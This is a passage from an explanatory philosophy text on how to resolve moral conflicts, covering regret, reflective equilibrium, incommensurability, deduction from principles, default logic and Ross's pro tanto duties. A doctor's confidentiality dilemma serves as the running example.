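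Williams held a similar view. In one of his examples, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to satisfy a goddess who is delaying his expedition against Troy. It seems that he both ought and ought not to kill her. But Williams traced this to two separate duties, one to further the expedition and one to spare his daughter, which conflicted only because the goddess delayed the fleet.

Marcus's definition answers the charge that a code which produces dilemmas must contradict itself. It does not identify which line of the derivation is false, and as McConnell observes, it is no use to someone who has to act in this world. A defence lawyer may have to keep a client's confidences and also tell the court if the client commits perjury. Knowing that clients never lie in some other world does not help her. McConnell thinks people want a moral theory to provide guidance as well as be consistent, and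 a theory that recommends two incompatible acts fails to provide it.

### The regret that remains

Williams also thought philosophers had paid too little attention to what people feel after a conflict. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he wrote that whether a person is admirable depends a good deal on what they feel in various circumstances. We would think less of Sartre's student if he joined the Free French and never thought of his mother again. If he stayed with her, it would also be fitting for him to feel bad about the comrades he did not join.

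Some philosophers infer that the student would have done wrong either way. This follows only if he should feel remorse or guilt, which normally include a belief that one has done wrong. McConnell replies that the student need only feel regret, which is appropriate whenever something bad has happened, even if nobody could have avoided it. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain she causes, but she will not think she has acted wrongly. Insisting that the student should feel remorse assumes that he has done wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

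Guilt is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing. McConnell describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy whose sledge skids under Bill's car. Bill could not have seen him coming and is not at fault. Most of us would still understand if Bill felt guilty, and would be disturbed if he announced that he owed the parents nothing.

Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, also challenges Williams, arguing that he needs to say more to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. The idea of a pro tanto duty partly explains this, since such a duty still counts after it is defeated. For example, a doctor who rightly warns the partner might still apologise to the patient. Regret is therefore good evidence that a defeated duty still matters, but it does little to show that neither duty defeated the other.

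### Sidgwick's assumption and Rawls's alternative

John Stuart Mill argued that morality needs one ultimate principle to settle conflicts between other principles, and he thought it was the principle of utility. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, identified the assumption behind this argument. According to Henry Richardson's entry on moral reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sidgwick held that a conflict between two considerations can be rationally resolved only by a third that is more general and better warranted than either. If the third conflicts with something else of equal standing, a fourth must decide between them, and so on. The appeals can end only with a principle that has no equal, so the assumption leads naturally to a single supreme principle.

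The assumption has some appeal. If one doctor cares most about the patient's partner and another about the patient's trust, repeating "prevent harm" and "keep confidences" will do little to settle their disagreement. If they agree to do whatever will lead to the fewest serious infections in the long run, they can investigate how many patients would avoid clinics if doctors warned partners.

But a more general principle is not always better justified. Most people are surer that Socrates's friend should not get his weapon back than they are of any general theory that explains why. If silence prevented slightly more infections overall, the two doctors might reasonably doubt their new principle rather than agree to leave this partner in danger.

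The political philosopher John Rawls offered an alternative to Sidgwick's hierarchy of principles. When considerations conflict, he wrote, "we work from both ends". We sometimes change a judgment about a particular case to fit a principle, and sometimes change a principle to fit a judgment we are confident about. The result is justified because its parts support one another, and no part has to rank above the rest.

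The doctor might begin with the principle that doctors should never disclose a diagnosis without consent. It seems clearly wrong to let an unsuspecting person catch a serious disease, so the doctor revises the principle to allow disclosure whenever someone else is at risk. But that would permit telling an employer that a clerk has a bad cold, which also seems wrong. The doctor revises the principle again, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together.

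Sartre's student could have reasoned in a similar way. He wanted both to avenge his brother and to help defeat an unjust invader. On reflection, he might have decided that revenge was not part of his duty, and then asked whether the rest of his case for leaving was still as strong. Richardson describes considerations treated this way as "not so much compared as transformed".

Rawls's method makes it plausible that people can resolve a conflict rationally without a supreme principle, but it does not guarantee that they will all resolve it the same way. Another doctor might be more confident about confidentiality than about the partner's claim, and might attribute the urge to warn to sympathy for someone in danger. That doctor could adjust their other views to fit and end up with a set that is just as coherent, so coherence alone would not show which doctor was right.

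### Incommensurability and parity

Mill and Sidgwick wanted a common measure for conflicting considerations. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) calls values "incommensurable" if no single unit measures both, and "incomparable" if we cannot rank them at all. Values can be incommensurable without being incomparable. No unit measures both a patient's embarrassment and another person's death, but the death is obviously worse.

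Chang also argues that things can be compared only in some particular respect. One stick can be greater than another in length or mass, but not simply greater, and two careers may be comparable for financial security but not for well-being. How values rank depends on what matters in the situation. Human life is usually more important than good food, but an emergency doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day does not misjudge the value of life by working only sixteen and spending some of the remaining time on fine meals. This dependence on the situation is a further reason to doubt that a fixed ranking of values could settle every conflict.

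Richardson distinguishes metaphysical from deliberative incommensurability. Two values are metaphysically incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, regardless of what anyone knows about them. Two options are deliberatively incommensurable if, before choosing, a person has no single scale that adequately represents everything that bears on the choice.

Either kind can occur without the other. There might be a fact about whether the partner's safety matters more than the patient's trust, even though the doctor cannot measure them. Conversely, comparing two options on one scale might be useful even if no such scale is strictly correct. Richardson compares this to physicists' use of the ideal gas laws, which no real gas obeys exactly.

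The main argument for metaphysical incommensurability is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one, but it does not seem to. The legal career is therefore not better than, worse than or equal to the musical one.

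The same reasoning could apply to Sartre's student. Suppose he learned that the wait in Spain would be a week shorter than he had thought. Leaving would then be slightly better than before, but he would hardly conclude that he ought to go.

This is suggestive but not decisive, because ignorance would produce the same reaction. Someone who does not know which of two suitcases is heavier will still not know after adding a sock to one, even though one is in fact heavier. Donald Regan thinks that, of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, though we sometimes cannot tell which. John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. On his view, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

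Chang believes there is a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal, but it makes sense to compare them. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks a small difference in creativity could not make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

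The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. Someone who distrusts that reasoning may also distrust the argument about sculptors. Still, parity describes well how hard choices feel to many people.

Which of these explanations is correct matters to the person choosing. If one option is better and the student cannot tell which, he has reason to keep thinking or to find out more. If the options are incomparable or on a par, further comparison will not show that one is better. Many philosophers believe that a choice between incomparable options cannot be rationally justified, which would leave him with something like Sartre's bare choice. Comparison can still rule out other options. Staying and leaving may be on a par, but both are better than collaborating with the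 Germans.

### Four questions about a proposed resolution

Suppose a colleague tells the doctor, "Warn the partner, because the danger outweighs the duty of confidence." Four questions help assess this or any other way of resolving a conflict.

1. **Does it give a verdict?** The colleague's advice rules out silence but does not settle how to warn the partner. Sartre's advice to his student ruled out nothing. Tossing a coin always gives a verdict, which shows how little a verdict is worth on its own.

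2. **Does it give a reason beyond the verdict?** Richardson points out that calling one duty stronger than another may only be a way of repeating which of them won. "The danger outweighs the confidence" adds little to "warn the partner". The colleague would be giving a reason by saying that the infection is permanent and that the partner cannot take precautions against an unknown danger.

3. **Does it carry over to like cases?** The same reason should support a warning whenever another partner is in the same danger. It gives far less support in the case of Mr K, whose virus treatment had made undetectable, so a different verdict there is not inconsistent. But if the colleague would stay silent to protect a friend whose partner was in equal danger, the stated reason cannot be the whole explanation. It takes some care to decide which cases are alike, since a fact that matters in one case may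 matter less in combination with other facts.

4. **Can someone who disagrees check it?** A sceptical doctor can look up how likely the partner is to catch the disease, and can study whether warnings drive other patients away. If the colleague says only that the danger feels weightier, there is nothing to look up.

A bad resolution can do well on most of these questions. A rule that doctors should side with whoever's name comes first alphabetically would give verdicts, apply to every similar case and be easy to check, but alphabetical order is no reason to expose anyone to a disease. A good resolution can also do badly on them, as when an experienced doctor makes the right decision but can't explain it. Colleagues who disagree then have to rely on the doctor's track record, but in cases like this one it may never become clear which decisions were right.

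## Deduction from principles

In a deduction from a principle, the verdict follows logically from a universal norm and a statement that the present case falls under that norm.

### The practical and the legal syllogism

The pattern goes back to Aristotle's practical syllogism, which combines a general major premise with a minor premise about the particular situation to reach a decision. For example, everyone should exercise, and I am a person, so I should exercise. Aristotle treated the conclusion as an action, so someone who put these premises together would go for a walk. But an action cannot follow logically from premises, so deductivists take the conclusion to be a judgment about what one ought to do, and leave it to the person to act on it.

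Lawyers reason in the same way. Anyone who drives through a red light must pay a fine, and Jones drove through a red light, so Jones must pay a fine. In symbols:

1. ∀x (Fx → OGx): everyone who is F ought to do G.
2. Fa: a is F.
3. OGa: a ought to do G.

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy calls a scheme of this kind the "Subsumption Formula" and contrasts it with a "Weight Formula" for balancing. Both set out the premises that support a legal result, but only the Subsumption Formula reaches it by the rules of logic.

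If the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, and people who disagree can find out which premise they disagree about.

### Two valid arguments for the doctor

Suppose the patient will never agree to tell his partner. The doctor can argue from the duty to prevent harm:

1. A doctor whose patient is putting an unsuspecting person in serious danger ought to have that person warned.
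2. This doctor's patient is putting his partner, who suspects nothing, in serious danger.
3. So this doctor ought to have the partner warned.

The doctor can also argue from the duty of confidence:

1. A doctor whose patient has confided a diagnosis and refuses to share it ought not to disclose it.
2. This doctor's patient has confided a diagnosis and refuses to share it.
3. So this doctor ought not to disclose it.

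Both arguments are valid, and both minor premises seem true. But if warning the partner means disclosing the diagnosis, the doctor cannot act on both conclusions, and checking the logic again will not resolve the conflict.

Accepting both norms as they stand would also imply that the doctor ought to do every possible act. Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, illustrates the problem with someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. One rule implies that she ought to keep the date, and another that she ought to save the child. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of "ought", combines these into a duty to do both, which is impossible. Since anything follows from an impossibility, the logic also implies that she ought to do anything whatever. Knoks concludes that we have to change our view of moral principles, the logic that governs them, or both.

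### Vehicles in the park

A syllogism also needs a minor premise, which logic does not supply. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but less clearly bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, a feature of language he later called "open texture". In debatable cases, someone has to decide whether the word applies before anyone can deduce what the rule requires.

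The Supreme Court faced such a question in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), when it had to decide whether a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines covered an aeroplane. It held that the law did not. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, suspects that Hart took his example from this case.

Hart warned that a judge can make such a choice look like logic. A judge might think of a typical vehicle, notice that it travels on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treat these features as a definition. It would follow that bicycles are allowed in the park but a child's electric car is not. The deduction would be valid, but the result would depend on which features the judge chose.

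The word "disclose" in the doctor's case has a penumbra too. Suppose a health agency warns the partner without naming the patient, but the partner can work out who it was. It is unclear whether the doctor has disclosed the diagnosis. If not, the two duties do not conflict, because warning through an agency satisfies both. A dictionary will not settle this, and most people would try to answer it by considering what confidentiality is for.

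The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that people always have to understand a rule's purpose to tell whether it applies. He took Hart to mean that interpreting a rule is usually a matter of working out what its individual words refer to. In reply, he imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. As Schauer explains, Fuller was denying that the meaning of words alone could give a rule a core of clear cases, not just adding another borderline case.

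The example shows that a clear rule can have a silly result, but not that the rule is unclear. A park keeper with orders to apply the rule literally would know what to do about the truck. In law there may be good reason to follow the exact wording, because a legislature chose it. *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text*, a response to Alexy, makes the related point that balancing principles and interpreting an authoritative text can both be rational, but being rational is not the same as being externally constrained. Morality has no authoritative text. Nobody enacted "keep confidences" in those words, so a doctor cannot defend a silly application of it by pointing to the wording. Fuller's argument is therefore more persuasive about ethics than about law.

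### Relevant descriptions

A person can also be sure what every word means and still not know which description of an act to reason from. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, complained that Kant was so strict about lying that he never considered describing a lie as anything but a lie. If someone lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, the act can be described as a lie or as a lie that saves a life. A norm about lies and a norm about lies that save lives could lead to opposite verdicts.

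She raised a similar objection to Mill. On her reading, he held that we should follow a principle based on utility if only one covers an act, and calculate the act's consequences if none does or if several do and conflict. But we can describe almost any act so that it falls under several such principles. If so, Mill's followers would have to calculate far more often than he supposed.

Anscombe also doubted that a list of plain facts could guarantee that a description such as "owes money" applies. If a grocer delivers the potatoes that a customer ordered and sends a bill, the customer normally owes him for them. But the potatoes might be a raffle prize and the bill a joke. She argued that no theory could provide for every exception, because we can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the significance of the facts we have listed. It is reasonable to conclude that the customer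 owes the money, but this does not follow logically from the delivery and the bill.

O'Neill relates the problem to Kant's distinction between determinant and reflective judgment. In determinant judgment, a person already has a general concept and asks whether something falls under it, as when a birdwatcher checks whether a bird is a chaffinch. In reflective judgment, the person starts with the bird and tries to work out what kind it is. Subsumption is determinant judgment, so it begins only after someone has chosen a description.

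The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman proposed that people learn "rules of moral salience" in childhood, which lead them to notice the morally important features of a situation. O'Neill compares these rules to an early warning system. She doubts that they solve the problem, and asks how much of a role Kant's categorical imperative would still have. Her question applies to any deductive account. A doctor trained to notice danger to third parties will see phoning the partner as protecting someone, while one trained to notice breaches of privacy will see it as exposing a patient. Each then needs only a short deduction to reach a decision.

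The doctor in our case, however, has noticed both descriptions and knows that both matter. The remaining difficulty is with the norms.

### Exceptions

Neither of the doctor's major premises seems true without exception. The norm about confidence would forbid the doctor to disclose a diagnosis even to save a hundred lives. The norm about harm would require a warning even if the warning provoked the patient to attack his partner.

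The deductivist has to choose between a false norm and an invalid argument. The norm that doctors should always keep confidences allows a valid deduction but is false. Replacing "always" with "normally" makes the norm true, but then nothing follows about a particular case, because that case may not be normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, loose principles of this kind are useful in everyday reasoning but useless in a strict practical syllogism.

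In deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If it follows from our premises that Socrates is mortal, it still follows after we learn that he had a snub nose. But a new fact can overturn a moral verdict. Someone who has promised to come to dinner ought to go, but not if a child is drowning on the way.

Knoks compares two ways to allow for this. One gives each rule a weight, as with pro tanto duties. The other adds an "unless" clause, as in "keep your dinner date unless a child needs rescuing." Knoks proves that the model with weights is equivalent to part of the model with "unless" clauses, although philosophers usually treat the two as rival views. Both models take as given which rule gives way when two conflict.

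An "unless" clause also has to list every exception, and Knoks acknowledges the worry that it could become extremely complicated. A realistic confidentiality rule would need exceptions for court orders, child abuse, gunshot wounds and patients unfit to drive, and someone would have to judge whether to add another for the partner.

### The conflict in default logic

Default logic is a formal theory of rules that have exceptions. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, John Horty uses it to explain how reasons support conclusions. A default rule X → Y lets a person conclude Y from X unless something defeats the inference. For example, if Tweety is a bird, we may conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, the stronger rule that penguins do not fly defeats the first rule.

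For the doctor's case, let

- R = the patient is putting his partner at serious risk
- C = the patient has confided the diagnosis and refuses to share it
- N = the doctor has the partner notified

and let the two duties be default rules:

- δ₁: R → N
- δ₂: C → ¬N

R and C are both true, so the facts trigger both rules. Horty calls any set of rules that a person might rely on a "scenario". A triggered rule is binding in a scenario if its conclusion does not contradict what the scenario already supports, and if no stronger triggered rule supports the opposite. An acceptable scenario contains all the rules that are binding in it and no others. (Horty adds a technical condition, so that a rule such as "if A, then A" cannot justify itself.)

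| Rules the doctor relies on | Rules that are then binding | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | δ₁ and δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ only | δ₁ | Yes |
| δ₂ only | δ₂ | Yes |
| Both | Neither | No |

Relying on neither rule is unacceptable because it ignores two rules that nothing in the scenario opposes. Relying on both leads to a contradiction. Each of the other two scenarios generates what Horty calls an "extension": everything that follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the chosen rules. Both extensions are consistent, but one includes notifying the partner and the other includes not notifying them. The standard example in the field has the same structure. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so one extension makes him a pacifist and the other does not.

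Horty considers three responses to multiple extensions. The first is to pick one arbitrarily, which he thinks is sensible but hard to turn into a logic. The second is credulous, accepting a duty if at least one extension supports it, so the doctor both ought to notify the partner and ought not to. The third is sceptical, accepting a duty only if every extension supports it, so the doctor has neither duty. A review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the credulous approach allows moral conflicts and the sceptical one excludes them.

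The credulous approach also avoids the absurd duty to burn down the surgery. No single extension includes both notifying and not notifying the partner, so the doctor has no duty to do both. This improves on standard deontic logic, but the doctor still has no verdict to act on.

### Where a priority could come from

The logic works equally well whether δ₁ or δ₂ is stronger. If δ₁ is stronger, it defeats δ₂, so only the scenario with δ₁ remains acceptable, and the doctor should have the partner notified. If δ₂ is stronger, the doctor should not.

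Horty lists four sources of priority: specificity, reliability, authority and our own reasoning. Specificity explains why the rule about penguins defeats the rule about birds, since all penguins are birds. But neither of the doctor's rules is a special case of the other, because a patient can confide a diagnosis without endangering anyone, or endanger someone without having confided a diagnosis. We could write a more specific rule for patients who do both, but we would have to decide whether it should require a warning or forbid one.

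Reliability matters when two witnesses disagree, but it is harder to see what would make one duty more reliable than another. An authority could rank the doctor's duties, and a law requiring a warning would at least settle what the doctor must legally do. But in this case the law and the GMC's guidance both permit a warning without requiring it.

The doctor must then work out the priority by reasoning. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), an article that preceded the book, Horty shows how default rules can set the priorities among other default rules. The doctor might accept one rule that gives priority to preventing harm when the harm would be permanent, and another that gives priority to confidentiality when a breach would affect many future patients. If both apply, these priority rules conflict too, and the doctor needs another rule to rank them. Horty's system can represent all these rules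 and correctly derive the result once somebody supplies the last ranking.

A rule can also be set aside without being outweighed by a stronger one. In an example Horty borrows from Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy a good education, but sending him there would undermine support for public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise excludes the concern for public education from the decision rather than outweighing it. Nothing in the doctor's case excludes either duty in this way. The patient's consent would have, but he refuses to give it.

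### Ranking the principles in advance

One way to rescue deduction is to rank the principles before any case arises. In a strict, or "lexical", ranking, a person must satisfy the highest principle completely before considering the next, much as the second letter affects the order of words in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Furlan gives several examples in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. Rawls ranked his two principles of justice. In bioethics, Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above beneficence, and Robert Veatch put principles that do not depend on consequences above those that do.

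The best argument for a fixed ranking of principles is that it prevents people from adjusting the weights to suit themselves. If a doctor dislikes a patient, the danger to the patient's partner may seem weightier than it otherwise would. If confidentiality always comes first, the doctor's feelings don't affect the decision, and patients know what to expect before they say anything.

But a strict ranking ignores how much is at stake. If confidentiality always comes first, the doctor must keep a trivial secret even when someone will die as a result. If preventing harm always comes first, the doctor must reveal a grave secret to spare someone a slight harm. We could rank confidentiality below preventing grave harm and above preventing slight harm, but we would then need to judge which harms are grave.

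A ranking also cannot settle a conflict within a single principle, as Sophie's predicament showed. Engelhardt's ordering leaves the doctor's choice open, because respect for autonomy gives reasons both to speak and to stay silent. The patient has decided to keep his diagnosis private, but his partner is deciding whether to sleep with him without knowing the most important fact about that decision.

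### Exceptionless rules

Philosophers in the natural-law tradition, who derive morality from human nature and the basic goods of human life, often defend rules without exceptions. Such rules could conflict. Prohibitions rarely conflict with one another, since a person can refrain from lying, stealing and killing all at once, but a duty to help others could require violating a prohibition. Alan Donagan, a philosopher in this tradition who published *The Theory of Morality* in 1977, responded by limiting the duty to help to what a person can do by permissible means.

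If "never disclose a patient's confidence" is such a prohibition, the doctor may protect the partner only by means that don't disclose the diagnosis, such as further persuasion. The two duties then no longer conflict, and the doctor can deduce that a direct warning is wrong.

If the prohibition on disclosure has no exceptions, the partner may become gravely ill because nobody warned them. Most defenders of exceptionless rules would avoid this by making the prohibition narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they can distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and intending something as a means from accepting it as a side effect. Some critics consider these distinctions too subtle. Neither clearly helps the partner, since a doctor who stays silent only allows the disease to spread, and a doctor who gives a warning discloses the diagnosis as a means of protecting the partner.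 So the prohibition needs an explicit exception, and deciding where to put it raises the original problem again.

Even a consistent set of prohibitions leaves many choices open. Anscombe believed in absolute prohibitions, but in an unpublished manuscript quoted in *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019), she pointed out that a morality consisting only of these "would leave you free to do anything else whatever". Under such a morality, a doctor who must not disclose the diagnosis could spend an hour persuading the patient or never raise the matter again.

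### One principle and two levels

If there is only one basic principle, no other basic principle can conflict with it. Mill gave this role to the principle of utility, relying on the assumption that Sidgwick later made explicit. The doctor's syllogism would then begin with the premise that a person ought to do whatever produces the most well-being. All other disagreements would be about facts, which people could in theory settle by investigation.

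To see what facts the doctor would need, suppose that a warning is certain to protect the partner and that the only alternative is silence. Let p be the chance that the partner catches the disease without a warning, and H the harm that one infection does. Let n be the expected number of extra infections elsewhere if news of the warning makes other patients avoid doctors, and d the patient's distress. The doctor should give the warning if

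pH > nH + d

If d is small compared with H, the decision depends on whether p is greater than n. Medical studies can give the doctor a fair idea of p. But hardly anyone could estimate how many infections one doctor's single warning will cause among strangers, so the doctor lacks the minor premise of an otherwise trivial deduction. If p is 0.2, for example, a warning is right if n is 0.05 and wrong if n is 0.3.

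Mill advised relying on familiar rules instead. R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, developed this into a two-level theory. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up, such as "keep confidences". At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Hare described two extreme types of thinker and held that real people have something of both. The "archangel" is an ideal thinker who could always think critically. "Proles" have little information and tend to favour themselves, so they should mostly rely on their intuitive principles.

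Hare's theory explains why the doctor feels bound by both duties, since both are good principles to instill in doctors. It also explains how the conflict can have a solution, because there is only one standard at the critical level. But it requires the doctor to think like an archangel when the simple principles don't settle what to do, and the doctor is no better at estimating n than before.

Someone who follows Hare also has to recognise when the ordinary principles would lead them to act wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as their principal task of recognition, and notes a long dispute over whether they can limit this task. If the doctor checks every case for exceptions, the two levels collapse into one and the doctor is calculating all the time, but checking only rarely means that some real exceptions will go unnoticed.

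### Gert's moral rules and the "checklist" charge

Bernard Gert, an American philosopher, thought morality was a public system, which everyone it governs knows and can rationally accept. It includes ten general rules, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty", and a procedure for justifying violations. A person who wants to break a rule first describes the violation using a fixed list of morally relevant features. One of these, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether the person would break the rule intentionally or only knowingly. The person then asks whether an impartial, rational person could favour everyone knowing that they may break the rule in such circumstances.

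With K. Danner Clouser, Gert used this system to attack the four principles of biomedical ethics. In "A Critique of Principlism" (1990), they charged that the principles are only a checklist of matters worth remembering, with no unifying theory to explain how they are related or what to do when they conflict. Furlan similarly complains that Beauchamp treats the principles as foundational without supplying a theory to support them. Furlan also reports that defenders of the principles sometimes derive autonomy from Kant, justice from Rawls and beneficence from utilitarianism. This makes the charge more plausible, because a Kantian argument for one principle and a utilitarian argument for another will not show which should give way.

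The doctor's case supports Clouser and Gert up to a point. Beneficence counts in favor of both warning the partner and keeping the patient's confidence, so naming the principle does not help the doctor choose. A checklist is still useful, because a doctor who thinks only about the danger to the partner may need reminding that other patients depend on confidentiality.

Keeping confidences is part of a doctor's duty, so a warning breaks one of Gert's moral rules. Preventing harm is what Gert calls a moral ideal, which morality encourages but does not generally require. Under his procedure, the doctor must ask what would happen if everybody knew that doctors may warn partners in such cases. This is a better question because it makes him consider future patients and rules out a private exception for a patient he dislikes.

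But Gert's system does not restore deduction, because he accepted that impartial, rational people who agree on the facts can rank harms differently and so disagree about which violations to allow. One person might worry more about the partners whom nobody warns, and another about the patients who stay away. So although his system has the unity that the four principles lack, it does not always settle the conflicts they leave open.

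### Where deduction succeeds

Deduction still works when one norm clearly applies, the case is a central example of what the norm covers, and no other norm gives a serious reason against the verdict. Such cases are very common. If a colleague asks a nurse to backdate a patient's consent form, the nurse can deduce that she should refuse, and looking for subtler considerations would waste her time.

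These cases are easy to forget because nobody argues about them. Hart accused the legal realists, American sceptics about rules, of exaggerating the uncertainty of law by overlooking them. Even if there are borderlines, he wrote, "there must first be lines". The realists studied difficult appeals, which reach the higher courts precisely because the law is unclear. According to Schauer, some realists knew that such cases were unrepresentative. Karl Llewellyn wrote that lawsuits stand to ordinary disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" does to normal life. Books on ethics have the same bias, since they discuss Sartre's student and not the many sons who never thought of leaving.

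Deduction also helps with hard cases by showing what a person cannot consistently believe. The doctor's two syllogisms prove that if both minor premises are true and the two verdicts cannot both be right, at least one of the norms has an exception. A doctor who has said "I never break a confidence" and "I never leave anyone in danger" has to give up one of these claims.

### How deduction answers the four questions

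Deduction gives a verdict when only one norm applies. In the doctor's case, it gives two incompatible verdicts, and a priority rule that removes one of them has to come from outside the deduction.

The syllogism also gives a reason for its verdict by citing a norm and a fact that brings the case under that norm. But the reason is only as good as the norm, and even the alphabetical rule could be the major premise of a valid argument.

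Deduction extends to similar cases at least as well as any other method, because a universal norm applies to every case that fits its terms. But the norm may also cover cases it shouldn't. If the doctor's norm required a warning whenever a patient has a serious infection and refuses to tell his partner, it would also require a warning to Mr K's wife, who was at much lower risk.

Someone who disagrees with the conclusion of a deduction can check every step and identify the premise they reject. A colleague might accept both of the doctor's norms as pro tanto duties and agree about the danger, but reject the premise that preventing harm takes priority here. The doctor could try to deduce that premise from a more general one, but the colleague could ask for a defence of that too. At some point the doctor will have to say that the danger to the partner simply matters more in this case.

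## Intuition in the situation

W. D. Ross thought that moral deliberation often has to end with a judgment that isn't deduced from anything. A person studies the situation, forms an opinion about which duty matters more in it, and acts on that opinion.

### Ross's list of duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists seven kinds of pro tanto duty, without claiming that the list is complete:

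- **Fidelity:** keeping promises, including implicit ones, such as the undertaking not to lie that people give by entering into a conversation.
- **Reparation:** making up for one's own wrongful acts.
- **Gratitude:** returning the services that others have done.
- **Justice:** bringing about a distribution of happiness that matches what people deserve.
- **Beneficence:** making other people better off.
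- **Self-improvement:** improving one's own character or understanding.
- **Non-maleficence:** not injuring others, which Ross considered more binding than helping them.

Ross's main opponent was the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is whichever produces the most good. Suppose Ross has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could help the victims of a serious accident by breaking the promise. Both philosophers agree that he should help, Moore because helping produces more good, and Ross because he has two duties and relieving distress is in these circumstances "more of a duty".

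To decide between these explanations, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise. Ross thought that hardly anyone would agree, and that only a much larger difference could justify it. A utilitarian may answer that broken promises weaken trust, so keeping this one produces 1,000 + x and breaking it 1,001 − y. Ross replied that we can raise the benefit of breaking the promise until it is slightly greater again. The utilitarian must then say that this tiny surplus justifies breaking the promise, which most people still don't believe.

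The example is good evidence that people do not think about promises as Moore's theory implies. It is weaker evidence that the theory is false, because Hare could say that a useful moral upbringing produces reluctance to break a promise for a small gain.

Ross does not list confidentiality as a separate duty. The doctor's duty to keep the patient's secret would presumably come under fidelity, since patients speak to doctors on the understanding that what they say will stay private, and the case for a warning would come under beneficence. Ross also suspected that utilitarians greatly exaggerate how much one broken promise damages general trust. If he was right, the doctor can worry less about how many other people will avoid clinics and more about what he owes his patient.

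But Ross's rough guidance does not settle the case. He held that keeping a promise normally comes before benevolence, except when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. Here the good is very great, but the promise is not trivial at all.

### Certain principles and uncertain verdicts

Ross believed that we know the general duties for certain. He thought that "Promises ought, other things being equal, to be kept" is self-evident in the way that an axiom of arithmetic is. It needs no proof once we are mature enough to think in general terms, though it may not be obvious to a small child. Children learn that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls, and eventually grasp that two and two must always make four. In the same way, they first see that they ought to keep this promise and that one, and later see that any promise creates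 a duty.

Ross argued that we are never certain what we ought to do all things considered. He held that a statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises, and a verdict about a particular act meets neither condition. It is not self-evident, because the act may have some features that tend to make it right and others that tend to make it wrong, as well as distant consequences that nobody has thought of. Nor does it follow from the principles, because they identify which features count but not how to combine them. Ross compared this to judging a poem, where a reader can list the beauties and defects but does not calculate from the list how good the poem is.

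He also compared duties to forces in physics. Gravity pulls a body one way, other forces pull it elsewhere, and its movement depends on all of them. The analogy helps only up to a point, because physicists have a rule for adding forces and Ross could find no general rule for weighing duties. He said, borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, that the decision rests with perception, and added that this sense of our duty is "highly fallible, but it is the only guide we have".

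Ross expected the objection that his theory gives people no principle for deciding what to do. He first replied that Moore is no better off, because anyone who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can only form an opinion about which is the greater good. He also argued that there is no reason to expect all duties to have the same basis. This second argument is a fair defence of having seven duties instead of one, but it does not help a person decide between two duties when they cannot fulfil both.

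### Seeing the verdict and judging the weight

An intuition can be a verdict on the whole situation. The doctor hears the patient refuse for the third time and simply sees that he should set a deadline. An intuition can also be a judgment about weight. The doctor has already recognised duties to the patient and to the partner, and he judges that the duty to the partner is weightier in this case. His verdict follows from that judgment.

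Ross relied mainly on judgments of weight, and he wanted people to reflect as fully as they could before making them. Two doctors who each just see a different verdict can do little more than report it. If they are weighing duties instead, each can describe what is on either side, and one may discover that the other believes the disease is curable. But they may agree about everything on both sides and still disagree about which side is heavier.

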